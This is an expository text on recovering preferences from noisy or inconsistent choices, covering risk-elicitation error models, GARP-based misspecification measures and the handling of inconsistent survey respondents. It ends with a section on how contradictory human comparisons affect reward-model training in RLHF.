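| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Transitive | 3.7 | 5.5% |
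| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Cycle | 23.7 | Below 0.1% |

The misfit statistic is twice the difference between two log-likelihoods, one computed from the model's probabilities and the other from the observed percentages. A check of the majority choices would flag only the last person. The person in the middle row passes that check even though the model describes their choices badly, so an analyst needs a test of fit as well as a coherence check.

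Ten trials per pair are barely enough for such a test, since a chance of 5.5% is just above the usual 5% threshold. With 20 trials per pair and the same percentages, the statistic would double and the chance would fall to 0.7%.

The person's preferences may be coherent despite the poor fit. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C 60% of the time, B, C, A 20% of the time and C, A, B 20% of the time would produce exactly these percentages. So would someone who always ranks them A, B, C but finds A and C hard to compare, with an error rate of 40% on that pair and 20% on the others. Both explanations violate the model's assumption that the difference between two options' scores determines how often each is chosen. For predicting the choice between A and C, the observed 60% is a better guide than the fitted 76%.

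### Where the error enters

An analyst modeling choice under risk also has to decide which quantity the error affects. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) show that the standard approach can make a very cautious person look less cautious. In their example, people choose between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Anyone with a relative risk aversion above about 0.19 prefers the $5. We would expect people to choose the gamble less often as their risk aversion rises.

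The table shows how often people choose the gamble under three error models. The precision is 1 in each, but the units differ, so the pattern within a column matters more than comparisons between columns.

| Relative risk aversion | Error added to utility | Error added to certainty equivalent | Error added to risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 55% |
| 0.32 | 33% | 25% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 4% | 36% |
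| 2 | 33% | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 2% | 1% |

When the error affects utility, the percentage of gamble choices falls until relative risk aversion reaches 0.75 and then rises again. It rises because the formula for u(x) gives smaller utility differences between these amounts as γ grows, while the noise stays the same size. Someone who chooses the gamble a third of the time could therefore have a relative risk aversion of either 0.32 or 2. Larger payoffs make this ambiguity worse because they move the turning point down towards the level of risk aversion at which people are indifferent.

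Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the error to the risk aversion parameter instead. Each choice then follows a different level of risk aversion, and the probability of choosing the riskier gamble always falls as average risk aversion rises. They estimated both models on earlier experimental data from 253 people. Estimated relative risk aversion was 0.66 with errors on utility and 0.75 with errors on the parameter. The gap was wider among the most risk-averse people (1.46 and 1.87). Estimates of impatience hardly differed (0.27 and 0.26), so how much the choice of model matters depends on what the analyst is measuring.

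Adding the error to the parameter also has a drawback, because the model then gives zero probability to choosing a gamble that is worse than the alternative at every level of risk aversion. A single slip on such a question, of the kind Birnbaum describes, would make the whole set of answers impossible under the model.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the criticism but think it goes too far. They point out that a more risk-averse person doesn't always have a stronger preference for the safer option. For example, replacing the €40 in the even chance of €10 or €40 with an even chance of €30 or €50 increases the risk but keeps the average payoff the same. The original gamble's certainty equivalent is 32 cents higher than the new one's if γ is 1, but only about 1 cent higher if γ is 5, because an extremely cautious person looks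 almost exclusively at the worst outcome, which is €10 in both. A model can reasonably predict that this person will choose almost at random. The problem is the question, which is poorly suited to measuring high levels of risk aversion.

Adding the error to the certainty equivalent works well when one option is a sure amount. When both options are risky, the choice probabilities can move in the wrong direction under the formula used here. One proposed alternative is to add the error to the payment that would make each option as good as the best one.

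How the analyst estimates noise may matter more than any of these choices. When Keffert and Schweizer assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, the model with errors on utility squeezed people's estimated risk aversion into a narrow range. When they estimated each person's noise separately, its results mostly agreed with those of the other models. Using simulations, Conte and Hey (2026) similarly find in *REDRUM* that the precision parameter absorbs changes in the scale of utility if the analyst estimates it together with risk aversion. Distortions can still arise if the scale differs across questions and the model imposes the same noise on all of them.

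These results don't show which estimate is most accurate, because nobody knows the participants' real risk aversion. But an analyst can at least fit more than one error model and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Separating inconsistency from misspecification

A model can fit badly because no utility function explains the choices or because the analyst's formula is too restrictive, an error called misspecification. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2016; journal version 2018) measures the two separately for choices from budgets.

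They start with a candidate utility function and calculate, for each purchase, the lowest cost of reaching the same utility at the same prices. If a person spent €10 but could have reached that utility for €8, the misfit is 20%. The analyst combines the misfits across purchases and looks for the parameters that make the total as small as possible. Halevy and colleagues prove that if the analyst allowed every well-behaved utility function, the smallest possible misfit would equal Varian's measure of inconsistency. A narrower family of functions can only do worse, so

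total misfit = inconsistency + misspecification.

We can apply this to the shopper who bought 4 apples and 2 loaves in week 1 and 2 apples and 4 loaves in week 2. If the analyst assumes a Cobb-Douglas utility function, under which people spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, the best fit gives the goods equal shares. This ranks bundles by the number of apples times the number of loaves. Both bundles score 8, so in each week the shopper could have reached the same utility with the other bundle for €8 instead of €10. The average misfit is 20%. Varian's index for these purchases was 0.9, so inconsistency accounts for 10 percentage points of the misfit. Misspecification accounts for the other 10, which a more flexible formula could reduce.

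The split depends on how the analyst measures misfit. Halevy and colleagues also describe a version that counts the purchases a utility function fails to explain and measures inconsistency with the Houtman-Maks index. A Cobb-Douglas shopper who spends 80% of the budget on apples would buy exactly the week 1 bundle. That shopper's utility function explains one of the two purchases, and no utility function can explain both, so misspecification is zero on this measure.

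Two people from the 2007 experiment by Choi and colleagues show why it is useful to distinguish inconsistency from misspecification. Halevy and colleagues fitted a formula that lets people give the better of two equally likely outcomes too much or too little weight. One person's choices satisfied GARP perfectly, yet the misfit was 13.2%, all of it from misspecification. The other person violated GARP 114 times, but the misfit was only 5.6%, of which 2.9 percentage points came from inconsistency. An analyst who dropped people for violating GARP would therefore have kept the person whose choices the formula describes less well.

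### An experiment comparing two methods

A more common way to fit choices from budgets is nonlinear least squares, which selects the parameters whose predicted bundles lie closest to the chosen ones. But a predicted bundle can be far from the chosen one even when the person likes both equally. Suppose someone who likes risk divides tokens between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. If tokens cost the same in both, the person's best choice is to put everything in one account, and either account is equally good. If the model predicts one and the person chooses the other, the distance is as large as possible.

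Halevy and colleagues compared the two methods with 203 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Each person first chose from 22 budget lines. The software immediately estimated their parameters with both methods and created nine pairs of options, one safe and one risky, for which the methods predicted opposite choices. The participants, who didn't know that the two parts were connected, then chose from each pair.

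| Group | People | Choices predicted correctly by the cost-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 203 | 54.0% |
| Neither method found that the person overweights the better outcome | 150 | 52.3% |
| At least one method found this | 53 | 58.7% |
| Both methods found this | 29 | 62.5% |

Least squares was right in the remaining cases, so a coin toss would score 50%. The overall advantage is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was measured only on pairs designed to make the methods disagree, so it doesn't show how well either predicts ordinary choices. The cost-based method predicted at least seven of the nine choices correctly for 61 people, and least squares did so for 42. Neither method was clearly better for the other 100.

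The largest difference was among people who seemed to overweight the better outcome, and this reflects an identification problem. Such people may avoid whole regions of a budget line, so their choices provide little information about how they would rank the options there. Halevy and colleagues constructed two imaginary people with different preferences who would make the same choice on every one of the 22 lines, so asking about those lines again would never distinguish them. The pairwise choices in the second part of the experiment can, because they offer options from the regions these people avoid.

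### Keeping every compatible value

When the data can't determine a single answer, the analyst can report every answer that fits. Varian's bounds on preferences do this for purchase data, ranking as many bundles as the purchases allow and leaving the other comparisons open. In the earlier example, they leave open whether the shopper prefers 4 apples with 8 loaves or 8 apples with 2 loaves.

Robust ordinal regression applies the same idea to multicriteria decisions. The analyst turns each answer into a constraint, as in the previous section, but keeps every set of weights that satisfies the constraints. For each pair of options, a linear program finds the largest and smallest difference in value that the constraints allow. A preference for one option over another is necessary if the first is at least as good under every compatible set of weights, and possible if this holds for at least one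 set.

Suppose a person's answers imply that salary weighs at least as much as holiday, and holiday at least as much as commute. We compare two new jobs with the current one.

| New job | Salary | Holiday | Commute | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 points higher | 10 lower | 5 lower | 1.7 to 20 points higher |
| Z | 10 points higher | 15 lower | 8 higher | From 2.5 lower to 10 higher |

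X is better than the current job whatever the exact weights, so the analyst can recommend X over it without further questions. The analyst can't tell from the answers whether Z is also better than the current job. An analyst who picked weights from the middle of the range, about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, would report that Z is 2.8 points better, which hides that the person might prefer to stay. In fuller versions of the method, value can be any increasing function of the score on each criterion, which widens the ranges further.

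However, ranges can be too wide to help with a decision. If the answers contradict one another, no parameter value is compatible with all of them.

### Linking random utility to GARP

Banzhaf's working paper *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (2026) combines set-valued estimation with random utility to deal with such contradictions. It is about how much people would pay for public goods. Suppose a household agrees to pay $30 to restore 10 kilometres of stream, but refuses to pay $20 to restore 4 kilometres. If every kilometre has the same value, that value is between $3 and $5, so the household would pay between $60 and $100 for 20 kilometres.

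Suppose the household also refuses to pay $20 for a different 10 kilometres. This implies a value of at most $2 per kilometre, which contradicts the first answer. Banzhaf adds an error to the utility of each option, as in a random utility model, but looks for the smallest errors that make the answers consistent. At $3 per kilometre, the latest refusal requires an error of $10. At $2, the first acceptance requires an error of $10, and at $2.50 each requires $5. Any value between $2 and $3 requires a total error of $10, and any value outside that range requires more. The full method also requires the errors to have the same average whatever the attributes of the options.

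The errors are equivalent to the adjustments that efficiency indices make when choices violate GARP. A $10 error can represent $10 wasted by mistake or a passing taste worth $10, and the choices alone don't show which. The difference matters for advice, because an adviser would want to correct a mistake but respect a taste.

Standard logit models treat the errors as part of what people enjoy, which leads to odd valuations. In a logit model with λ equal to 1, adding an exact copy of the only available option raises expected utility by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the person can take whichever copy has the higher error. For the person whose log-odds rise by 0.4 for each €1,000 of salary, a second identical job offer would appear worth about €1,700. Banzhaf objects that in such models even an option worse than an existing one in every respect has value.

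The application uses a survey about ecosystems damaged by years of acid precipitation in the Southern Appalachian Mountains. The new method puts the average household's willingness to pay for a set of improvements between $44 and $210. A mixed logit model, in which tastes vary between households, gives $49. That estimate is near the bottom of the range, and much of its apparent precision comes from the model's assumptions.

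The new method has an average error of about $0.75, compared with about $75 in the mixed logit, and needs no error at all for 97% of observations. Banzhaf concludes that a model without random tastes is much closer to the data than standard methods suggest. However, the comparison is biased towards the new method, because the method chooses the smallest errors possible and lets each household have its own values, and a household that answers only a few questions has few chances to contradict itself.

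### When more choices lead to the true preference

More data doesn't fix a misspecified model. If the person with percentages of 80, 80 and 60 answered a million questions, the Bradley-Terry scores would still be about 0.58 apart and the model would still predict 76% for A over C, but the analyst would be more confident in that wrong prediction.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show when an analyst can eventually find a person's true preference without assuming a particular formula for it. The person makes pairwise choices without errors, and after each one the analyst picks any preference that fits all the choices so far. These preferences converge on the true one if three main conditions hold.

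- The questions eventually cover the whole range of options. The options in them must come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the analyst must ask about every pair of the options used.
- Indifference is never widespread. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, a small change to the two must be able to make the preference strict.
- The set of preferences that the analyst considers is closed, which means that a sequence of preferences from the set can't converge on one outside it.

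The method can fail without the last condition. Suppose a person always prefers more of a good, in amounts from 0 to 1, and the analyst asks about every amount except exactly 0. The analyst could fit a utility function that starts at 1 for an amount of 0, drops steeply to 0 at a tiny amount, and then rises steadily back to 1. This fits all the answers as long as the drop ends below the smallest amount in the questions. With more questions, the drop moves closer to 0 but never disappears, so the analyst never learns that having nothing is the worst outcome. Assuming from the start that the person prefers more to less would rule out such functions.

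When people make errors, Chambers and colleagues choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, which is the same principle as removing the fewest arrows. They prove that this preference converges on the true one if the questions are drawn at random from the whole range, ties almost never occur, and people follow their true preference more than half the time on each question. The analyst doesn't need to know the error rates, which can differ between questions. In the three-pair example, the method ranks the options A, B, C whether A and C are easy or hard to compare, but it doesn't estimate the distances between them.

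The result assumes a single true preference. It would not help with the adviser who ranks the meeting places differently each day, because there is no single ranking to find. The theorem also allows intransitive preferences if the analyst includes them, so convergence alone is not evidence of coherence.

The number of answers needed depends on how easily the questions separate the true preference from others. Suppose the analyst replaces the true preference with one that differs from it by more than the tolerated amount. Expected agreement with the person's answers then drops, and Chambers and colleagues use the smallest such drop to measure how easily the questions separate preferences. If the set of preferences is not too flexible, the number of answers that guarantees a given accuracy grows with one over the square of this drop, so halving the drop from 2 percentage points to 1 multiplies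 the number by four. This result applies to expected utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes.

Well-chosen questions can make estimation considerably faster. In Banzhaf's simulations, where people have linear utility and make no errors, the range of possible values shrinks even if the questions are random, but it shrinks almost to a single point after 50 choices when each price depends on the previous answers. However, choosing questions this way leaves less of the redundancy needed to detect errors.

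Finding the right preference doesn't guarantee finding the right utility function. Dividing all utilities by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on never changes the ranking, but the utilities approach zero, and a utility of zero for everything would mean complete indifference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this problem can arise even when decision theorists regard a utility representation as unique. The paper solves it for choices between sums of money that depend on uncertain events. If people always prefer an option that pays more in every event, then data that reveal their preferences also reveal the components of the standard utility models. For expected utility, these are the person's beliefs about the events and their utility function for money.

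## Excluding inconsistent respondents or modelling their errors

When people fail a coherence check, analysts often delete their answers and estimate preferences from everyone else's. The remaining answers are easier to fit, but the people who gave them may differ from the population the analyst wants to study.

### Who fails the check

In the snack experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues, second graders were much less likely than older participants to satisfy GARP. If we kept only the participants who satisfied it, the second graders' share of the sample would fall from 24% to 11%, and average snack tastes would shift towards those of older participants.

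An analyst who knows everyone's age can give the remaining second graders more weight. This works only if the children who passed like the same snacks as the children who failed. It doesn't help when the preference affects the chance of passing. Suppose half of a population would make 3 safe choices on a list of gambles and the other half would make 6, for an average of 4.5. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second fail the check, the average among the rest is 4.7. Weighting by age or education can't correct this if the two groups have the same ages and education levels.

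Whether respondents fail a consistency check also depends on the questions. People make more mistakes when they find two options almost equally good, so those with strong preferences are more likely to pass a strict check. A longer questionnaire gives everyone more chances to fail.

### Deleting "irrational" answers in health surveys

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between described options, such as two clinics with different costs and waiting times. *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (Lancsar and Louviere, 2006) discusses two common reasons for deleting answers. Some people fail a test of non-satiation, for example by choosing an option that is worse in one respect and no better in any other. Others appear to have lexicographic preferences, meaning that they always choose the option that is best on one attribute,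 regardless of the other attributes.

Lancsar and Louviere warn that researchers may be deleting valid preferences, though they don't claim that all such answers are rational. A patient who chooses the more expensive of two clinics with otherwise identical descriptions may assume that a higher price means better care. Another patient always chooses the shorter wait when the waits differ by months and the costs by only €10. This patient may be willing to wait longer for a bigger saving than the questions offered. Excluding patients like the second removes those who care most about waiting and makes short waits look less valuable than they are.

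Excluding inconsistent respondents also reduces the models' statistical power. Lancsar and Louviere recommend caution, partly because random utility models may be able to accommodate inconsistent answers.

Answers that seem to ignore cost have a particularly large effect on estimated willingness to pay, because it is an attribute's weight divided by the weight on cost. This is why *Analysis of choice inconsistencies in on-line choice experiments* concentrates on inconsistent answers about cost in environmental valuation. If shortening a wait by a month has a weight of 0.4 and each euro has a weight of 0.02, a month is worth €20. If answers that seem to ignore cost halve its estimated weight, the value doubles to €40. Excluding the respondents who gave those answers returns it to €20, which is right if they overlooked the cost but too low if they didn't mind paying.

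The choices alone may not show which explanation is correct. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle had respondents think aloud during a discrete choice experiment to find out how well the usual tests detect violations of the axioms. An analyst can do the same with a few people in a pilot study before deciding on an exclusion rule.

### People who switch more than once

A widely used price list, introduced by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, has ten rows, each offering a choice between a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, chooses the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one after that. More cautious people switch later. Some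 people switch back and forth, and many researchers exclude them.

The number of people this rule removes depends on how well the experimenter explains the task. Bruner (2011), in *Multiple switching behaviour in multiple price lists*, read out a script stressing that only one decision would determine earnings. The share of people who switched more than once fell from 13.3% to 2.3% with one version of the list, and from 25.8% to 6.7% with the other. The samples were small, with 31 people in the control sessions and 45 in the others according to Bruner's 2008 note, so the first drop is from four people to one. Yu, Zhang and Zuo, in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, also reduced multiple switching with a nudge, and found evidence that people misunderstand this task. Improving the instructions is better than deleting such people or modelling their answers as noise.

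Multiple switching is also related to risk aversion, the trait that the list measures. *Correlates of Multiple Switching in the Holt and Laury Procedure* (Grüner, 2017) found that it was less common among people who rated themselves as more risk-averse and among economics majors. An analyst who drops multiple switchers is therefore likely to overestimate average risk aversion.

*Risk and punishment revisited* (Engel and Kirchkamp, 2016) reports a similar pattern. Of the 72 participants, 13 gave inconsistent answers, and most of these seemed relatively willing to take risks. But random answers alone could produce this pattern. The average participant made about six safe choices, while someone answering at random makes five on average and so looks less cautious. Grüner's result avoids this problem because it uses people's own ratings of their risk aversion.

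Some researchers prevent multiple switching by asking people directly for their switching point. Engel and Kirchkamp point out that this also hides how reliable each person's answers are.

### Why ignoring errors causes bias

Holt and Laury's own suggestion was to keep everyone and count the safe choices. A risk-neutral person makes four. If they answer each row at random with probability 0.3, the expected number is

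0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3,

because random answers average five safe choices in ten rows. The person now looks slightly risk-averse. In a list where a risk-neutral person makes six safe choices, the same calculation gives 5.7, and the person looks slightly risk-seeking. Collecting more people doesn't help, because the errors push the average in the same direction every time.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested whether this bias could explain reports that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. A sample of Danish adults completed two price lists and a test of reasoning with visual patterns. The first list leads most people to switch early and the second to switch late. The first two rows of the table are for someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.25, about the average in the experiment. The correlations, from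 Andersson and colleagues' 2013 working paper, are for the 905 people who switched at least once in both lists.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices without errors | 3 | 6 |
| Average with 30% random answers | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Correlation of cognitive ability with safe choices | −0.12 | +0.08 |

People with higher ability tended to make fewer safe choices in the first list and more in the second. A real link between ability and risk aversion should have the same sign in both lists, so the pattern suggests that people with lower ability answer more randomly. Both correlations are small, however.

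Excluding multiple switchers would not have solved the problem. If people's errors were independent from row to row, exclusion would remove almost all of the bias, but it would also discard much of the sample. Only 28% of risk-neutral people who answer each row at random with probability 0.3 would give consistent answers, and those people would make almost exactly four safe choices on average. But a careless person might also pick a single switching point at random. If this happens with probability 0.3, and every count of safe choices from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the expected number is again 4.3 and the person always passes the check. Andersson and colleagues got essentially the same results when they kept only people who switched exactly once, which suggests that some errors came from picking a switching point at random.

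They also fitted a model to both lists together. When they assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, higher ability was associated with slightly lower risk aversion. When they let noise vary with ability, age and education, this association was no longer significant. Noise was lower for people with higher ability or a long university education, and higher for older people. The change in the association is weak evidence by itself, because the association was originally significant only at the 10% level and the estimate moved by less than its standard error. The opposite correlations in the two lists are more convincing. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, supports the same explanation and notes that random choices look like risk seeking in most tasks.

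People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares, and the appropriate policy depends on why. Andersson and colleagues see little reason to encourage them to invest if they dislike risk, but financial education or clearer products might help if they are making mistakes.

### Correcting for error with duplicate questions

Even errors that average out to zero cause bias when the analyst uses the measured trait to explain something else. Suppose half of the variation in a measure of risk aversion is error. If the analyst uses this measure to predict how much people save, the estimated effect will be half its true size, because much of the measured difference between people isn't real.

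An analyst can correct this by measuring the trait twice. If the two errors are independent, they add to the variance of each measurement but not to the covariance between the two. The usual estimate of the effect is

covariance of savings with the first measurement / variance of the first measurement.

Replacing the variance with the covariance between the two measurements removes the bias. In this example the covariance is half the variance, so an estimated effect of 0.2 becomes 0.4. To use all the data, the analyst can repeat the calculation with the measurements swapped and combine the results.

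Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed statistical techniques to account for measurement error and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students, who were paid according to their answers. They replicated three classic experiments and found that accounting for the error changed the results substantially. They warn that ignoring it may lead researchers to identify "new" phenomena that do not exist.

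A noisy control variable can create a spurious effect. Suppose women in a sample save more than men only because they are more risk-averse. If half of the variation in measured risk aversion among people of the same sex is error, controlling for this measure removes only half of the gap in savings, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that sex has a separate effect. Averaging two measurements would still leave a third of the gap, but the covariance method would remove all of it in a large sample.

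Duplicates are less useful when errors are not independent or don't average out to zero. Someone who misreads a question in the same way both times gives matching answers, so the correction is too small. In the price list, errors don't average out to zero. If 30% of answers are random, someone who would otherwise make k safe choices makes 0.7k + 1.5 on average, so true differences between people shrink by 30%. The covariance method corrects for variation around this average but not for the shrinkage, so it overestimates the effect of one extra safe choice by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

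Using lists with opposite biases can help. The risk-neutral person averages 4.3 and 5.7 safe choices, which add up to 10, as do the correct counts of 4 and 6. But the biases cancel only at that level of risk aversion. Someone who should make 6 and 8 safe choices makes 5.7 and 7.1 on average, and so looks less cautious than they are on both lists. Andersson and colleagues therefore recommend combining balanced lists with a model that allows noise to differ between people.

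### Estimating preferences and errors together

In a joint model, the analyst estimates each person's preference and error rate at the same time. For a Holt-Laury list, Engel and Kirchkamp use

P(risky choice) = 1/(1 + e^(−√τ(p − c))).

Here p is the chance of the higher payoff, c is the chance at which the person is indifferent between the gambles, and τ is the precision of their choices. Someone with a high τ almost always switches near c, while someone with a τ of zero is equally likely to choose either gamble in every row.

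Ten answers provide little information about one person's τ, so the analyst usually makes the model hierarchical by adding a second level, which assumes that c and τ vary across people according to distributions that the analyst also estimates. Information about the group then helps to estimate each person's c and τ. In a Bayesian version, the analyst starts with broad assumptions about these distributions and updates them with everyone's answers.

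The model moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further if their answers are less reliable. Suppose the average is six safe choices and true preferences have a variance of 2. Two people both have an initial estimate of nine, with an error variance of 0.5 for the first person and 6 for the second. If all the distributions are normal, the first person's answers get a weight of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, for a final estimate of 8.4. The second person's answers get a weight of 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, for a final estimate of 6.75.

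Modelling respondents' errors avoids the need for an arbitrary cut-off. The model gives someone with one odd answer slightly less weight instead of excluding them, and the results reflect the uncertainty about everyone's preferences. It also uses contradictions as information. In *How to deal with inconsistent choices on multiple price lists* (2019), Engel and Kirchkamp call inconsistency a resource because it shows how precisely the list has measured a trait.

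Engel and Kirchkamp's example uses an experiment in which groups of four people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and a fifth person could punish them. Engel and Kirchkamp predicted that cautious people would respond more strongly to punishment. The last two columns of the table show how much, according to their estimates, someone increases their contribution after each unit of punishment.

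| Method | People | Effect of risk aversion on the response | Response with 4 safe choices | Response with 7 safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete inconsistent people | 59 | −1.17 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Count safe choices | 72 | −0.91 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Joint model, consistent people | 59 | −5.16 | 1.93 | 0.38 |
| Joint model, everyone | 72 | −3.64 | 1.61 | 0.52 |

Cautious people respond less under all four methods, which contradicts the prediction. The estimated effect is three to four times as large in the joint model, and modelling respondents' errors changes the result much more than choosing whom to include.

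Engel and Kirchkamp also simulated 100 data sets with known effects. The joint model recovered the effects fairly well, while counting safe choices gave estimates too close to zero. But they generated the data with the same kind of model they fitted, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the assumed form of the errors is wrong.

The model may be assuming too much noise and overcorrecting for it. For people with consistent answers, the median estimate of τ was 57.4. Under the formula above, someone with this precision and a c of 0.65 would give a consistent set of answers only 37% of the time, yet 82% of participants did. A full comparison would allow for the uncertainty in each person's τ.

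A joint model can also treat a systematic pattern as noise. Two participants chose the safe gamble more often as the chance of the higher payoff rose, the reverse of the model's prediction. The model estimated a precision close to zero for both. At least one seems to have followed the reversed pattern without exception, perhaps after confusing the two columns. From the estimates alone, an analyst would conclude that this person chose at random.

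The second level of the model adds further assumptions. Engel and Kirchkamp's starting assumptions treat risk aversion and precision as unrelated. If people who like risk also answer less reliably, as Grüner's results suggest, the model pulls their estimates towards an average that is too cautious for them. An analyst can allow risk aversion and precision to be correlated, but needs enough questions per person to estimate the correlation.

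### A defensible compromise

The analyst can start by separating signs of carelessness from unusual preferences. Answering faster than anyone could read the question is a reason to exclude someone whatever they chose, but always choosing the shortest wait is not, because it may be a real preference. The analyst should fix the exclusion rule before seeing the results, then report how many people it removes and how they differ from the rest in age, education and any separate measure of the trait.

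The next step is to estimate the preferences with and without the exclusions, and with errors modelled. For a simple percentage, the analyst can also work out how much the excluded people could change the result. Suppose 18 of 100 respondents fail the check, and 50 of the other 82 (61%) prefer a low-risk pension. The share among all 100 would be 50% if none of the excluded people preferred it and 68% if they all did. A majority for the low-risk pension is therefore likely but not certain.

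Analysts who model the errors still need a coherence test. They can simulate answers from the fitted model and check whether these contain as many contradictions as the real answers, and of the same kinds. If the simulated answers contain too few, the model may underestimate the noise, or some people may have preferences that it can't represent. Repeated questions help to distinguish these explanations.

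If the analyses disagree, the analyst should report only the conclusions that hold in all of them. In the punishment experiment, the analyst would report that cautious people responded less to punishment, but not how much less.

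## Training reward models on human comparisons

Developers of AI systems also have to decide whether to delete contradictory answers or model them, and they usually know much less about each person than an experimenter does. They collect comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores a system's outputs by how favorably people are likely to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often can't capture more complex preferences.

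### The steps of training

1. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and choose the better response. This is the collection stage.
2. Developers pool the labels, usually without recording who gave which, and remove some of them. A coherence check would belong here.
3. They fit a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. This is the estimation stage.
4. They train the language model to get high scores from the network.

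Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss under the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The network can score responses that nobody has compared, unlike a method that only assigns scores to a fixed list of options. The last step depends on this because the language model will produce new responses. Errors in the scores matter more than they would in a survey, because training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highly, even if the score is wrong.

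### What developers check

The usual checks are attention tests, filters and measures of agreement between annotators. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour, leaving 821, or about nine per person.

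Liu and colleagues filtered on a much larger scale and kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons. In the first phase, annotators verified a small set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and having a language model run any code. Other language models labelled more pairs, using the human labels as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, tested it against the human ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. In the second phase, they used reward models and language models to filter the rest without further human help. Their largest reward model outperformed all existing open ones on seven benchmarks.

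Filtering of this kind can improve predictions, but it can't replace a coherence test. A reward model's scores can't reproduce a cycle of preferences, so they must contradict at least one label in each cycle. Removing or relabelling the pairs whose labels contradict the scores therefore tends to erase the evidence of incoherence.

Many datasets contain no such evidence. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, offers two possible responses to each conversation. A cycle needs at least three options, so labels in this format cannot violate transitivity within a conversation. The same person also seldom rates the same output twice in the most widely used datasets, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

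Agreement between annotators is different from coherence, because people who disagree can each be coherent. When Anthropic's researchers published HH-RLHF in 2022, they reported agreeing with their annotators about 63% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements came from carelessness or differences in taste.

### Three sources of contradiction

Suppose a pooled dataset contains three labels for the same prompt: A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle could come from one person's mistake, one person's intransitive preferences, or disagreement between people. Repeating the questions and recording who answered would help separate these explanations.

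| Source | What repeated questions would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One person's error | The person's answers change from one occasion to the next | Clearer questions or more labels |
| One person's intransitivity | The same person gives the same cycle again | A model that allows cycles or includes the missing context |
| Disagreement | Each person has a stable ranking, but the rankings differ | A deliberate rule for combining people |

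Collecting more labels solves only the problem of random error, not that of disagreement between people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates disagreement with an example like the earlier one, in which three people each choose consistently but their pooled choices form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can represent such majority choices, so even unlimited data would not help.

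Comparing how well annotators agree with themselves and with one another gives a rough idea of how much of their disagreement is error. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts twice. Alpha was 0.44 between each person's two sets of labels and about 0.32 between people. Much of the disagreement between people was therefore also present within individuals, although some may have changed their labels because they had learned the task.

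The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent with themselves. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point, yet alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity, which looks more like stable disagreement. Neither study asked which response people preferred, so the figures don't apply directly to reward models.

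### How consistent annotators are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a retest in which ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. The last column of the table gives the error rate of a single answer, e, estimated from the earlier formula for reversals, 2e(1 − e).

| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Implied error rate |
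|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% |

These error rates are approximate. Some people may have changed their minds, and with so few comparisons the overall agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

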